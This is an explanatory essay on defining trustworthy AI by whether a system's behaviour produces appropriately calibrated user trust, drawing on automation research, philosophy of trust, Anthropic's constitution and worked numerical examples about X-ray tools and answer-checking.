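# Defining trustworthy AI by appropriate user trust: the case for the definition and its problems

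## What do trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) here means machines that perform tasks or make decisions that usually need human intelligence. Many computer scientists, ethicists and regulators want AI to be trustworthy, but people who work on it disagree about what makes it so. Many of them judge trustworthiness by properties of the machine itself, such as its accuracy or safety. Under an alternative, the appropriate-trust definition, an AI system is trustworthy if and only if its behaviour generates appropriate levels of trust in its users. A system that rarely makes mistakes can still fail to meet this definition, because its users may trust it too much, too little or in the wrong situations.

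Someone who says "I trust this tool" may mean that the tool is accurate, that they would rely on it when unsure, that it seems honest in some way, or simply that they use it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate these meanings and say that confusing them hinders progress in the field.

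To see how these four terms differ, suppose a hospital gives a doctor a program that reads chest X-rays and reports whether the patient has pneumonia. The doctor sees the X-ray and the program's answer, then decides on treatment.

### Facts about the system

Reliability is how often a system does a given task correctly under given conditions. For example, the tool might give the right answer for 95 of every 100 adult images from the hospital's main scanner, but only 80 of every 100 from the portable bedside scanner (these figures are invented). The tool's reliability depends on the task and the conditions, and the doctor's opinion of the tool doesn't change it.

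Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which a system merits trust, whether or not anyone sees it. Reliability is a large part of this, but most writers think it is not the whole. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people who work with automated machinery, sorts the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance covers what the machine does and how well it has done it. Process covers how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose covers why the designers built it and whether the user is keeping to what they intended. If the designers made the X-ray tool for adults, a doctor who uses it on an infant has gone outside its purpose, even if its record is good.

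Everett and colleagues add a moral side to trustworthiness, pointing out that a system can be reliable but unethical, or highly capable but deceptive. If the manufacturer had tuned the tool to recommend a costly follow-up scan more often than patients need one, its answers about pneumonia could be as accurate as before, but the doctor would still have a reason to trust it less. The European Commission's guidelines, which Everett and colleagues discuss, are similarly broad. They describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, all properties that a system can have without anyone noticing.

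### What the user believes, feels and does

Perceived trustworthiness is the degree to which a user believes that a system merits trust. The doctor can't observe the tool's merits directly, so she infers them from evidence such as a demonstration, a colleague's complaint or the first few cases. Psychologists have found that people judge one another's competence and morality from very little evidence, often automatically, and Everett and colleagues argue that people judge AI in the same way. Even a seemingly objective property such as accuracy looks different to different observers. Confidence in an algorithm also falls quickly after a visible error, especially on a task that people think is easy, so one obvious mistake in the first week could lower the doctor's estimate of the tool well below what it deserves. The evidence is mixed on whether users trust a system more when it shows its reasoning,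 as designers sometimes hope. Everett and colleagues conclude that engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but "they cannot program trust".

Trust is an attitude, a user's willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty when its failure could harm the user. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Their definition is among the most cited in work on AI.

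Each part of that definition matters. The agent can be a person or a machine, as long as it acts on someone's behalf. The definition includes goals because a doctor who has no use for the tool's answer has no occasion to trust or distrust it. It includes uncertainty because she would have no need to trust the tool if a laboratory test had already settled the diagnosis. She is vulnerable because a missed pneumonia, though it harms the patient first, also defeats her own purpose, and she has to answer for it.

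Lee and See found that earlier writers defined trust in different ways. Some called it an expectation. Others, including Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in their influential 1995 model of trust in organisations, called it a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. A few identified it with the state of dependence itself. To organise these definitions, Lee and See used a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. On a strict reading, trust is an attitude and willingness is an intention, so willingness comes one step after trust. Everett and colleagues separate the two less strictly, describing trust in their glossary as an attitude that reflects a willingness to rely. For most purposes the difference matters little, as long as the behaviour is not mistaken for the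 attitude.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the user's attitude to it. The doctor relies on the tool when she prescribes antibiotics because it reported pneumonia. She also relies on it, less visibly, when she sends a patient home because it reported nothing. Reliance comes in degrees, and trust is only one of its causes. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that it isn't worth the effort. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. A doctor who is tired after a night shift may accept every answer from a tool that she considers mediocre.

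Researchers have found that people's reported trust in AI does not always match their reliance on it. Everett and colleagues cite several studies in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. The reverse has been studied less, but some people who consider AI untrustworthy still revise their moral judgements after reading its advice. In one cross-cultural experiment, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisors than in human ones, but advice from either source changed their judgements by similar amounts.

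This last result comes from a preprint, a paper released before peer review, and it concerns moral advice, which people may treat differently from advice about X-rays. It also shows lower trust in AI than in people, which is weaker than outright distrust. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of the common practice of inferring trust from reliance. A hospital that counts how often its doctors accept the tool's answers has measured their reliance on the tool, but cannot tell from that count how much they trust it.

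Belief and attitude are harder to separate in practice. A researcher can ask people directly whether they trust ChatGPT, but many questionnaires combine that question with others about what the system can do. One widely used scale for automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system", and yields a single score. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate the two, or even should, since people often use "trust" to mean an assessment of performance. The two still differ, because ratings of a system's ability do not correlate perfectly with ratings of trust in it, and some people are more willing than others to trust anything at all. Two doctors could agree that the tool is right 95 times in 100, but only one of them might be willing to depend on it.

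Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people who trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, whereas disappointment is the fitting response if they merely relied. A doctor may be disappointed when an X-ray program fails, but the program can hardly betray her, which is one reason some philosophers deny that people can trust machines at all.

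### Cockpits and control rooms

The idea that trust should match merit predates current AI. It comes from research on automation, meaning machinery that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a human operator. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the concern to the early 1980s, when computer-based decision aids attracted wide interest. Early studies found that users tended to over-trust the advice of these aids, even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. Researchers called this tendency automation bias, or automation-induced complacency. By the late 1980s the concern extended to nuclear power plants. Too little trust also caused problems, and some accidents happened partly because operators gave too little weight to information from their control systems.

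In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines develops, with the aim of calibrating users' trust in decision aids. Calibrating trust means raising or lowering it to match what the machine merits. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit Muir with the idea that an operator first needs a mental model of the system accurate enough to understand and predict its behaviour. For the doctor, this would include knowing that the tool does worse on images from the portable scanner.

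A 1994 experiment showed that such knowledge may not be enough to change what people do. Bauhs and Cooke, whose work Mehrotra and colleagues summarise, gave users information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. This helped bring the users' confidence into line with the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Muir and Moray published experiments on operators' trust in 1996. Lee and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 with a simulated pasteuriser plant, but their data did not fit the original pattern. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The vocabulary does not depend on these experiments, but claims about how operators' trust responds to a machine's faults are less secure than the paper's frequent citation might suggest.

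Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, in which the operator stops monitoring the machine properly or lets its output bias a decision. Disuse is neglect of a machine that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

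According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, partly because even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that the doctor's tool catches 95 of every 100 patients who have pneumonia and correctly clears 95 of every 100 who do not. The hospital now uses it to screen 10,000 people, of whom 1 in 100 is ill. The tool raises 95 alarms among the 100 ill patients and 495 among the 9,900 healthy ones. Only about one in six of the 590 alarms is genuine, although the tool is as accurate as before. After a few weeks the doctor may stop looking at the alarms and therefore miss real cases. Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers often ignore the base rate, the share of cases in which the condition is present, when they decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing real cases.

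Lee and See connected misuse and disuse, which are behaviors, to operators' feelings. They began with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See contrasted these cases with operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

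Their picture of the problem is a simple graph. The horizontal axis gives the capability of the automation, which Lee and See also label its trustworthiness, and the vertical axis gives the user's trust. A diagonal line marks calibrated trust, trust whose level matches what the system merits. Above the line lies over-trust, which may lead to misuse. Below it lies what Lee and See call distrust, which may lead to disuse. Under-trust is the clearer name, because a user can trust a system a good deal and still trust it less than it merits. (They also considered how finely trust follows differences in capability between situations and between functions of the same machine.)

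Whether a level of trust is too high or too low depends on how reliable the tool is. If two doctors are equally willing to depend on their X-ray tools, but one tool is right far more often, the doctor with the more accurate tool may be under-trusting and the other over-trusting. Over-trust tends to lead to misuse, and under-trust to disuse, but not always, because reliance has causes other than trust. The doctor on the night shift misuses a tool that she does not over-trust. She already knows the tool's weaknesses, so a shorter shift might help her more than a lecture on them.

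## What does the definition say, and why do people find it attractive?

On the appropriate-trust definition, an AI system is trustworthy if and only if its behaviour generates appropriate levels of trust in its users. However well a system performs, it isn't trustworthy unless its behaviour produces appropriate trust. Producing appropriate trust is also enough to make a system trustworthy, so its accuracy, safety and fairness matter only because they affect how much trust is appropriate.

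The definition is best read as a summary of a view that researchers in several fields hold in part. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) comes close to its wording and gives two meanings of trustworthiness: a property of an AI that leads its user to trust it, and a property that justifies trusting it. The appropriate-trust definition combines them by requiring the system to lead people to trust it to a justified degree.

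In robotics, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) says that a safe and intelligible robot "still fails as a trustworthy system" if its users cannot correctly judge its abilities, likely failures and proper role. This supports the first claim, that a system needs to be understood correctly, but not the second, that nothing else is needed. The ANU policy brief *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?* recommends a "Goldilocks balance", with just the right amount of trust in AI. This is a policy goal, and someone could accept it while defining trustworthy AI differently.

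### The four parts

**Behaviour** covers what the system does that a user can notice. For the X-ray tool, this includes its answers, its stated confidence, its warnings and the images it declines to read. It is less clear whether a system's looks count. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* advises designers to match a robot's appearance and social cues to its real role and capability, since a robot that looks cleverer than it is will mislead people before it moves. A defender of the definition would probably include anything the designers built into the system.

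A salesman's promises and a hospital's training course affect users' trust, but they are not part of the system's behaviour. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* also recommends structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it alone. The resulting trust comes from the robot's behaviour if the robot runs the session, but much of it is due to the trainer if a human does.

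The word **generates** means that the system's behaviour must cause the user's trust. Suppose the doctor is wary of the tool's answers on images from the portable scanner, but only because a colleague warned her about them. Her trust is at the right level, but the tool did not cause it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a similar condition in research on automation, where trust counts as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The definition requires only that the system's behaviour cause it.

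A system's behaviour is never the only cause of users' trust in it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, describes how users start from their general readiness to trust and their sense of the risk, then revise their beliefs after a striking success or failure. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which a person's expertise and personality predicted their trust in AI. It is therefore more workable to read "generates" as saying that the system's behaviour moves users towards the right level of trust from wherever they started, since behaviour can't determine their trust alone. The definition also needs to cover a tool that nobody has used yet and that has therefore generated no trust. A defender can call that tool trustworthy if it would generate appropriate trust once people used it.

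**Appropriate** trust is roughly trust that matches what the system merits. If "merits" just means "is trustworthy enough for", the definition of trustworthy AI seems circular, and its defenders need to answer that objection. Appropriate trust could also mean one overall level of trust or different levels for different cases. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* adopts a definition of appropriate trust as a user's ability to know when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to. A doctor who trusts an X-ray tool to the right degree on average, but equally on every image, lacks that ability. The plural "levels" in the definition of trustworthy AI leaves room for this stricter standard.

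**Users** are the people who act on the system's output. The doctor is a user of the X-ray tool, but the patient usually is not, although the patient suffers most if it fails. Users also differ in how much they trust the same tool. An experienced radiologist might quickly notice that it performs poorly on portable-scanner images, while a junior doctor in the same hospital accepts every result. The tool would then generate appropriate trust in the radiologist and over-trust in the junior doctor. A defender of the definition can say that the tool is trustworthy only for the radiologist, or can judge it by its makers' intended users. The second option gives a single verdict, but makers could then improve that verdict by describing their intended users more narrowly.

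### Three rival definitions

Many official documents define trustworthy AI with a list of features. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) traces these lists to a research field called trustworthy computing. A 1999 US National Academies report, *Trust in Cyberspace*, laid the foundations of that field. An industry white paper later named security, privacy, reliability and business integrity as the four pillars of trustworthiness. Researchers turned such properties into questions about a system, such as whether it does harm and whether it is available when someone needs it. *Trustworthy AI* adds properties for AI, including fairness and accuracy on new data.

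Policymakers have drawn up similar lists. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that change after their release, describes the tradition that includes the European Union expert group's 2019 guidelines. In that tradition, trustworthy AI involves transparency, accountability, privacy, data governance, robustness and human oversight, as well as reliable performance. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an overlapping list.

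A list has practical advantages. An auditor can check many of the items without studying users, and items such as privacy protect people who never use the system. But a list gives no reason why its items belong together and no way to resolve conflicts between them. It also leaves out how anyone comes to trust the system. Goodman and Milne (2024), in *Signalling and rich trustworthiness in data-driven healthcare*, endorse the criticism that the EU group jumped from the importance of trust to the qualities of trustworthy systems without asking how trusting relationships might form. DCU TrustLAB's *Is it time for a unified approach to trust and AI?* also criticises the guidelines for never defining trust.

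The appropriate-trust definition explains why transparency and explainability belong on the list, since they can help users see how far to trust a system. Privacy is harder to explain. A defender of the definition might say that a tool that leaks patients' records merits less trust, so a doctor who doesn't know about the leak trusts it too much. This accounts for privacy, but only by making it one of the things that determine how much trust a system merits.

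The philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023) also discuss lists, and they agree that in the best cases a person's trust matches the trustworthiness of whatever they trust. But they think we need to understand what makes AI trustworthy before we can expect users to trust a particular system, whereas the appropriate-trust definition counts a system's effect on users as part of what makes it trustworthy.

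A second rival definition equates trustworthiness with reliability. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) found that practitioners in different industries described a trustworthy system in much the same way, as one that consistently does its intended job and nothing beyond it. One participant, who worked on telecommunications infrastructure, wanted "nothing more, nothing less" than the expected result. Another, from educational technology, stressed robustness, repeatability and reliability but added human oversight, so not everyone in the study defined trustworthiness by reliability alone. A third expected people to trust the system once they had built up confidence in it.

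The two definitions differ on that last expectation. Lee and See's examples, including the trusted autopilot and the rejected paper-mill controllers, suggest that trust often doesn't follow good performance. If it reliably did, a developer could concentrate on performance and leave users to work out how much to trust the system.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other material, creates a further difficulty for the practitioners' account. These systems are probabilistic and can give different answers to the same request. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a fundamental tension between this design and a demand for complete consistency. An imperfect system can more easily meet the appropriate-trust definition. Under that definition, a chatbot that is sometimes wrong could be trustworthy if people could tell from its behaviour when to check its answers.

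The third rival definition, quoted in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026), counts an entity as trustworthy if "sufficient evidence exists to support its claimed trustworthiness". This is attractive because developers cannot control whether people trust them, but can give people good grounds for doing so. *Update Opacity* quotes an international standard with a similar element, which defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way.

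A tool can pass the evidence test but fail the appropriate-trust test if its users haven't seen the evidence. Suppose the X-ray tool's maker has published a careful study showing that the tool does much worse on portable-scanner images, and claims only what the study supports. Nobody at the hospital has read the study, so the doctor still over-trusts the tool. The evidence definition also contains the word "trustworthiness". It specifies when a claim of trustworthiness has enough support, but it needs some other account of what the claim means.

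### Why a safe and reliable system may not be enough

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that safety and communication each need the other to be useful, which is one of the main reasons for caring about users' trust as well as the machine. They argue that a perfectly safe system that nobody understands produces blind acceptance or blanket rejection instead of calibrated trust. They also warn that explaining an unsafe system creates confidence that it doesn't deserve.

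Their explanation, like Muir's account of automation, is that users need an accurate mental model of the system. Without one, users rely on prior attitudes and superficial cues. A doctor who doesn't know how the X-ray tool fails may judge it by its polished interface or her general opinion of computers.

This argument draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and it overstates the choice. People can learn how far to trust something they don't understand, as most of us do with lifts and aspirin, but they need feedback. A doctor who soon learned whether each diagnosis was right could adjust her trust without knowing how the tool worked. If she rarely hears what happened to her patients, or the tool seldom fails, she may trust it too much or too little for years. The argument is strongest in those conditions, which are common in medicine.

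Haritz and colleagues think that better education is the remedy. They cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. In the most common kind, in which a system learns from labelled examples, almost 60% of the coded entries involved only invisible use, pressing buttons or deploying a finished model. If schools teach little about how these systems work, many people will begin using AI with a poor mental model, and the systems' behaviour will have to do more to help them trust appropriately. Haritz and colleagues write that a well-designed AI system should produce calibrated trust. This is close to the appropriate-trust definition, but they treat calibrated trust as a design goal and trustworthiness as a property of the system.

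Another reason for the definition's appeal concerns systems that are reliable overall but have weak spots users can't see. In the earlier invented example, an X-ray tool is right on 95% of images from the main scanner and 80% from the portable one. If the hospital takes 900 images on the main scanner and 100 on the portable one in a month, the tool gets 935 of the 1,000 right. A doctor told only that it is right 93.5% of the time trusts every answer equally. But the tool is wrong on 20 of the 100 portable images, about three times the error rate she expects. If she accepts all its answers, 65 errors affect her decisions that month.

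Now suppose a competing tool is slightly less accurate on both scanners, at 94% and 79%. It makes 75 errors in 1,000 images, 21 of them on portable images. But it marks all 100 portable images as doubtful, so the doctor reads those herself and catches 14 of the 21 errors, which leaves 61 errors in total. The less accurate tool leads to better decisions because she knows which images to check.

With different numbers, the first tool would be the better choice, for example if the doctor were bad at reading portable images or the second tool were much less accurate. A supporter of the reliability definition can also accept the example but call the second tool more useful, not more trustworthy. The disagreement is then about the purpose of the word "trustworthy". Reliability is a natural meaning if people use the word to judge how good a machine is at its task, but the second tool has the better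 claim to it if they use it to judge whether they can safely let the machine guide how much they depend on it.

The definition also discourages developers from treating more trust as better. A friendlier voice or an official-looking badge might make doctors trust the X-ray tool more without improving it. If they already trusted it enough, the tool would then be less trustworthy under this definition. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper about automated investment advice, takes a similar view of the signals developers use to show that a system is trustworthy. It describes their purpose as making people's assessment of the system more accurate, which for some systems means lowering trust.

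### Rich trustworthiness

The philosopher Karen Jones made a related argument about people in 2012. On her account, one person is trustworthy to another in a particular domain if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that the other is counting on her to do something as a compelling reason to do it. But we also need to know whom to count on, and for what. Jones therefore describes "rich trustworthiness", which also requires a person to be willing and able to signal reliably to others the domains in which they can depend on her. There must be at least one such domain.

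Suppose a doctor has two colleagues who are both excellent at reading children's X-rays and poor at reading adults'. One tells the doctor about this weakness, while the other gives every opinion in the same confident tone. Both may be trustworthy about children's X-rays, but only the first is richly trustworthy, and she is much easier to work with.

The appropriate-trust definition sets a similar requirement for machines, but it goes further than Jones does. She treats ordinary trustworthiness as a separate quality, which a person can have without signalling it well, while the definition makes the effect of the signals part of trustworthiness. Jones also requires a person to respond to the fact that someone is counting on them, which an X-ray program probably cannot do.

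Goodman and Milne apply Jones's idea to health data and AI. They start from what they call the trustworthiness recognition problem, in which two institutions make the same promise to look after patients' data, but only one will keep it. Because the promises are the same, the public can't tell the institutions apart. People may trust the wrong one, overlook the right one, or refuse to deal with either. Doubts can also spread between institutions that seem alike. If patients believe that one hospital trust in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) fails to keep data private, they are more likely to mistrust the others.

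Jones suggests that people can show they are trustworthy through their conduct, or by showing that they resemble others who have already proved trustworthy. Goodman and Milne point out that impostors can copy the resemblance, and that good conduct before a relationship begins doesn't guarantee good conduct later. They look for a solution in behavioural ecology, the study of how animal behaviour evolves. Biologists have argued that a signal is more likely to be honest when it takes effort or resources that cheats can't spare. A hunter's catch, for example, is better evidence of his skill than his boasts, which a bad hunter could also make. A restaurant's official hygiene rating works in roughly the same way, since the owner has to invest in hygiene to earn a good score.

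For AI in medicine, the costly signals might include disclosing biases in the training data and explaining how the system reaches its decisions, in terms the audience can use. Both take work and expose the developer to criticism. Goodman and Milne argue that a developer who takes on that work and risk is more richly trustworthy, and easier to recognise as such, than one who keeps everything hidden.

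Goodman and Milne also raise two objections to their own proposal. First, a costly signal proves only what it measures, so a hygiene rating doesn't show whether the food is good, and institutions may neglect whatever nobody rates. Second, people inside an institution have mixed motives. An engineer may want her model to relieve pressure on the NHS but also want to hide its poor training data to protect her career. Goodman and Milne call their argument "merely a theoretical step forward" and have not tested whether costly signals lead patients to place their trust better.

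Their problem raises a difficulty for the appropriate-trust definition. Suppose doctors trust a good X-ray tool to the right degree until a bad competitor appears that presents its answers in exactly the same way. The doctors can't tell the two apart, so they become wary of both. They now trust the good tool too little, so by the definition it is no longer trustworthy, even though the tool hasn't changed. Goodman and Milne avoid this result because they treat trustworthiness as a quality that nobody can observe directly and that is separate from the signals.

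### Anthropic's constitution

AI companies have begun to state similar aims. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude AI models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. The section "Preserving epistemic autonomy", which concerns people's ability to think for themselves, discusses the risk that people will become complacent and dependent on AI.

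Anthropic thinks people could rely on AI as they rely on good doctors and encyclopedias, without checking everything. This would require the AI to be suitably reliable and people's trust to be sensitive to that reliability. Anthropic wants Claude to help create conditions in which "human trust in AIs is suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted".

The second condition is very close to the appropriate-trust definition. The first adds a requirement, because people could respond correctly to an unreliable source by trusting it very little. That source would be trustworthy on the simplest reading of the definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's two conditions for healthy dependence. The passage also describes what Anthropic hopes for, and the company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

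A later section, "Being broadly safe", deals with a different kind of trust. It discusses how much freedom people, mainly an AI's overseers, should give it to act on its own judgement. Anthropic argues that humans can't yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough to justify trusting its judgement. It says that our trust in any person or system is usually "commensurate with our insight into their intentions and abilities", and that this insight comes from direct checks, a track record or both. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, and plans to allow more autonomy as trust grows.

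Anthropic admits that if it created a version of Claude with trustworthy values, it might still impose restrictions that it would regret if it could verify those values better. "Trustworthy" here describes something a model can be before anyone has good reason to trust it. The appropriate-trust definition rules this out if trust has to match the model's real merits. If trust has to match the available evidence instead, the cautious overseers may already trust such a model to the right degree.

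## What makes a level of trust appropriate?

Researchers agree that people can trust a system too much or too little, but they use different standards to judge whether trust is appropriate. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on the subject from 2012 to mid-2022. The most common term was "calibrated trust" (16 papers), followed by "appropriate reliance" (8) and "warranted trust" (6). Papers often defined the same term differently.

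Many of these definitions fit one of three standards. Trust may be appropriate when it equals the system's actual trustworthiness, when it equals the chance that the system's output is correct, or when it leads the user to the best decisions given what is at stake. A user's trust can meet one standard but not another, so whether a system counts as trustworthy under the appropriate-trust definition can depend on which standard is used.

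### Trust that equals trustworthiness

Mehrotra and colleagues write their own definition as an equation. A person's trust in an AI system is appropriate if and only if:

trust (as a belief) = actual trustworthiness

The left side is a belief about the system, so it is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to a willingness to depend. Mehrotra and colleagues chose this deliberately. They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning and sort the concepts in the literature into beliefs, intentions and actions. They treat appropriate trust as a matter of belief, and they call a correct intention given the system's trustworthiness "well-placed trust" and correct behaviour "justified trust". If a doctor believes the right things about her X-ray tool and intends to double-check its answers on portable-scanner images, but runs out of time and accepts them all, her trust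 is appropriate and well-placed but not justified.

Mehrotra and colleagues also separate appropriate trust from calibrated trust, which on their account requires a process of correction over repeated use. A new user whose first guess about a system happens to be right has appropriate trust without any such process. (Some researchers would deny that her trust is warranted, since the system's merits did not cause it.)

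The equation works well for comparisons. If a tool gets worse and the doctor's trust stays the same, she has moved towards over-trust. It is harder to say when the two sides are equal, because they have no common unit. The doctor might rate her trust at 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire, but nobody can rate the tool's performance, purpose and honesty on the same scale.

### Trust that equals the chance of being right

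Trust and trustworthiness can both be expressed as probabilities. One definition in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues compares how likely a person thinks a system is to satisfy a "contract", a statement of what the system is supposed to do, with how likely it actually is to do so. If the doctor thinks the tool has a 95% chance of reading an image correctly, and that is its actual chance, her trust is appropriate for that contract. Other contracts could concern privacy or honesty, and each would have its own probability. However, the definition doesn't include a rule for combining these probabilities into one level of trust.

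A probability also depends on which cases one counts. The X-ray tool was right on 93.5% of the month's images but on only 80% of those from the portable scanner. For each image, the doctor does best to use the figure for the scanner that took it, if she knows that figure.

The length of a task can matter as much as its type. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A model's 80% horizon is shorter, because models fail more often on longer tasks. Someone who can tolerate failure half the time could give the model longer tasks than someone who needs it to succeed four times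 in five. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so for longer tasks users have no well-measured probability of success to match their trust to.

Some researchers judge trust by how each answer turns out. One study in the review measured appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which participants followed the model when it was right and rejected its answer when it was wrong. This is a useful measure of results, but a harsh standard for a single decision. A doctor who accepts an answer with a 95% chance of being right has usually made a sensible choice, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

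### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a machine's capability with three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reports that a quarter of the articles in its core dataset cite Lee and See's paper.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability that the diagonal line on their graph represents.

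Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a doctor works with several tools. The worst is right half the time and the best almost always, but her confidence in them varies only from 80% to 85%. Her trust has poor resolution because it varies little between tools that differ widely in capability. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that when resolution is low, a large change in what a system can do produces only a small change in trust.

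Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to particular parts of the system. With high functional specificity, a doctor might trust the X-ray tool to detect pneumonia but not to measure the size of the heart. With low functional specificity, she would trust the whole tool equally. Lee and See also include temporal specificity, which concerns changes over time. If a faulty update made the tool worse for a week, a user with high temporal specificity would trust it less that week and more after the repair.

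Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration. A radiologist who underestimates every tool's accuracy by ten percentage points can still tell exactly how much better one tool is than another. A doctor whose trust is right on average but the same for every image lacks discrimination, the ability to trust a system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

### An example with 100 questions

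Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It gets 54 of the 60 easy ones right (90%) and 16 of the 40 hard ones (40%), for a total of 70 right answers.

The user gains 1 point by accepting a right answer and loses 2 by accepting a wrong one. If she checks the answer herself, she gets 0, because the effort cancels out the benefit. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it yields *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, or 3*p* − 2. This is better than checking only if *p* is above two-thirds.

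Ana thinks every answer has a 70% chance of being right. Since 70% is above two-thirds, she accepts them all. She gains 70 points from the right answers and loses 60 from the 30 wrong ones, for a net gain of 10.

Carl can tell easy questions from hard ones, and he knows the assistant's record on each. He accepts the 60 easy answers, gains 54 points, loses 12 and finishes with 42. He checks the hard answers instead of accepting them, which would have lost him 32 points.

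Both users are calibrated on average. Ana and Carl each expect 70 right answers, and Carl expects 54 of his from the easy questions and 16 from the hard ones. But their Brier scores differ. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's estimate and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Ana's estimate is off by 0.3 on each of the 70 right answers and by 0.7 on each of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a score of 0.21. Carl's score is 0.15. He does better entirely because he discriminates between the two kinds of question.

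A better Brier score does not always lead to better decisions, as two more users show. Dina underestimates the assistant on easy questions and overestimates it on hard ones. Emil judges the assistant accurately on hard questions but underestimates it on easy ones.

| User | Estimate for easy questions | Estimate for hard questions | Answers accepted | Points | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
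| Ana | 70% | 70% | 100 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Carl | 90% | 40% | 60 | 42 | 0.15 |
| Dina | 75% | 50% | 60 | 42 | 0.17 |
| Emil | 65% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

Dina's estimates are wrong for both kinds of question, so her trust is inappropriate by the probability standard. But each estimate is on the correct side of two-thirds, so she makes the same decisions as Carl and her trust is appropriate by the decision standard. Emil's estimates are more accurate than Ana's overall, yet he finishes with fewer points because his estimate for the easy questions is just below two-thirds, so he checks answers he should have accepted.

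The line between accepting an answer and checking it depends on the stakes. If users lost only half a point for accepting a wrong answer, accepting would be the better choice whenever the chance of a right answer was above one-third. All four users would accept everything and finish with 55 points. If they lost 10 points, accepting would be better only above about 91%, and all four would check everything. In either case, Ana's failure to distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones would not lower her score.

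By the decision standard, an assistant that gives users no sign of which questions are hard for it could be trustworthy for casual use but untrustworthy for more serious work. One definition in Mehrotra and colleagues' review applies this standard to teams of people and robots. Under that definition, trust is appropriate when the person uses the robot for the tasks it performs better or more safely than they do, and does the rest themselves. Whether trust is appropriate therefore depends on the person's skill as well as the robot's.

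The probability and decision standards suit different parts of trust. A user's belief about how often a system is right should match the facts whatever the stakes, but their willingness to depend on it should also reflect how much harm a mistake would do. A defender of the appropriate-trust definition could ask a system to give users accurate estimates of how often it is right. Each user would then decide how much risk to accept, so the system would not need information about everyone's stakes. But users such as Emil could still choose wrongly because of a small error near the point where their decision changes, so the estimates would need to be most accurate there.

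### Trust as less checking

In the example, checking an answer yielded nothing. Suppose instead that checking always gives the user a right answer, worth 1 point, minus 0.4 points for the effort. Each check then yields 0.6. Carl should still accept the easy answers, which yield 0.7 each on average, but he now gains from checking the hard ones. If the deduction for effort is only 0.2, he should check everything, although his opinion of the assistant hasn't changed.

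Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, defines trust partly by how much the user monitors the system. On this definition, anyone who relies on a system trusts it to some degree and, other things being equal, trusts it more the less they monitor it. Philosophers usually define trust as reliance plus something extra, such as a belief in the other party's goodwill.

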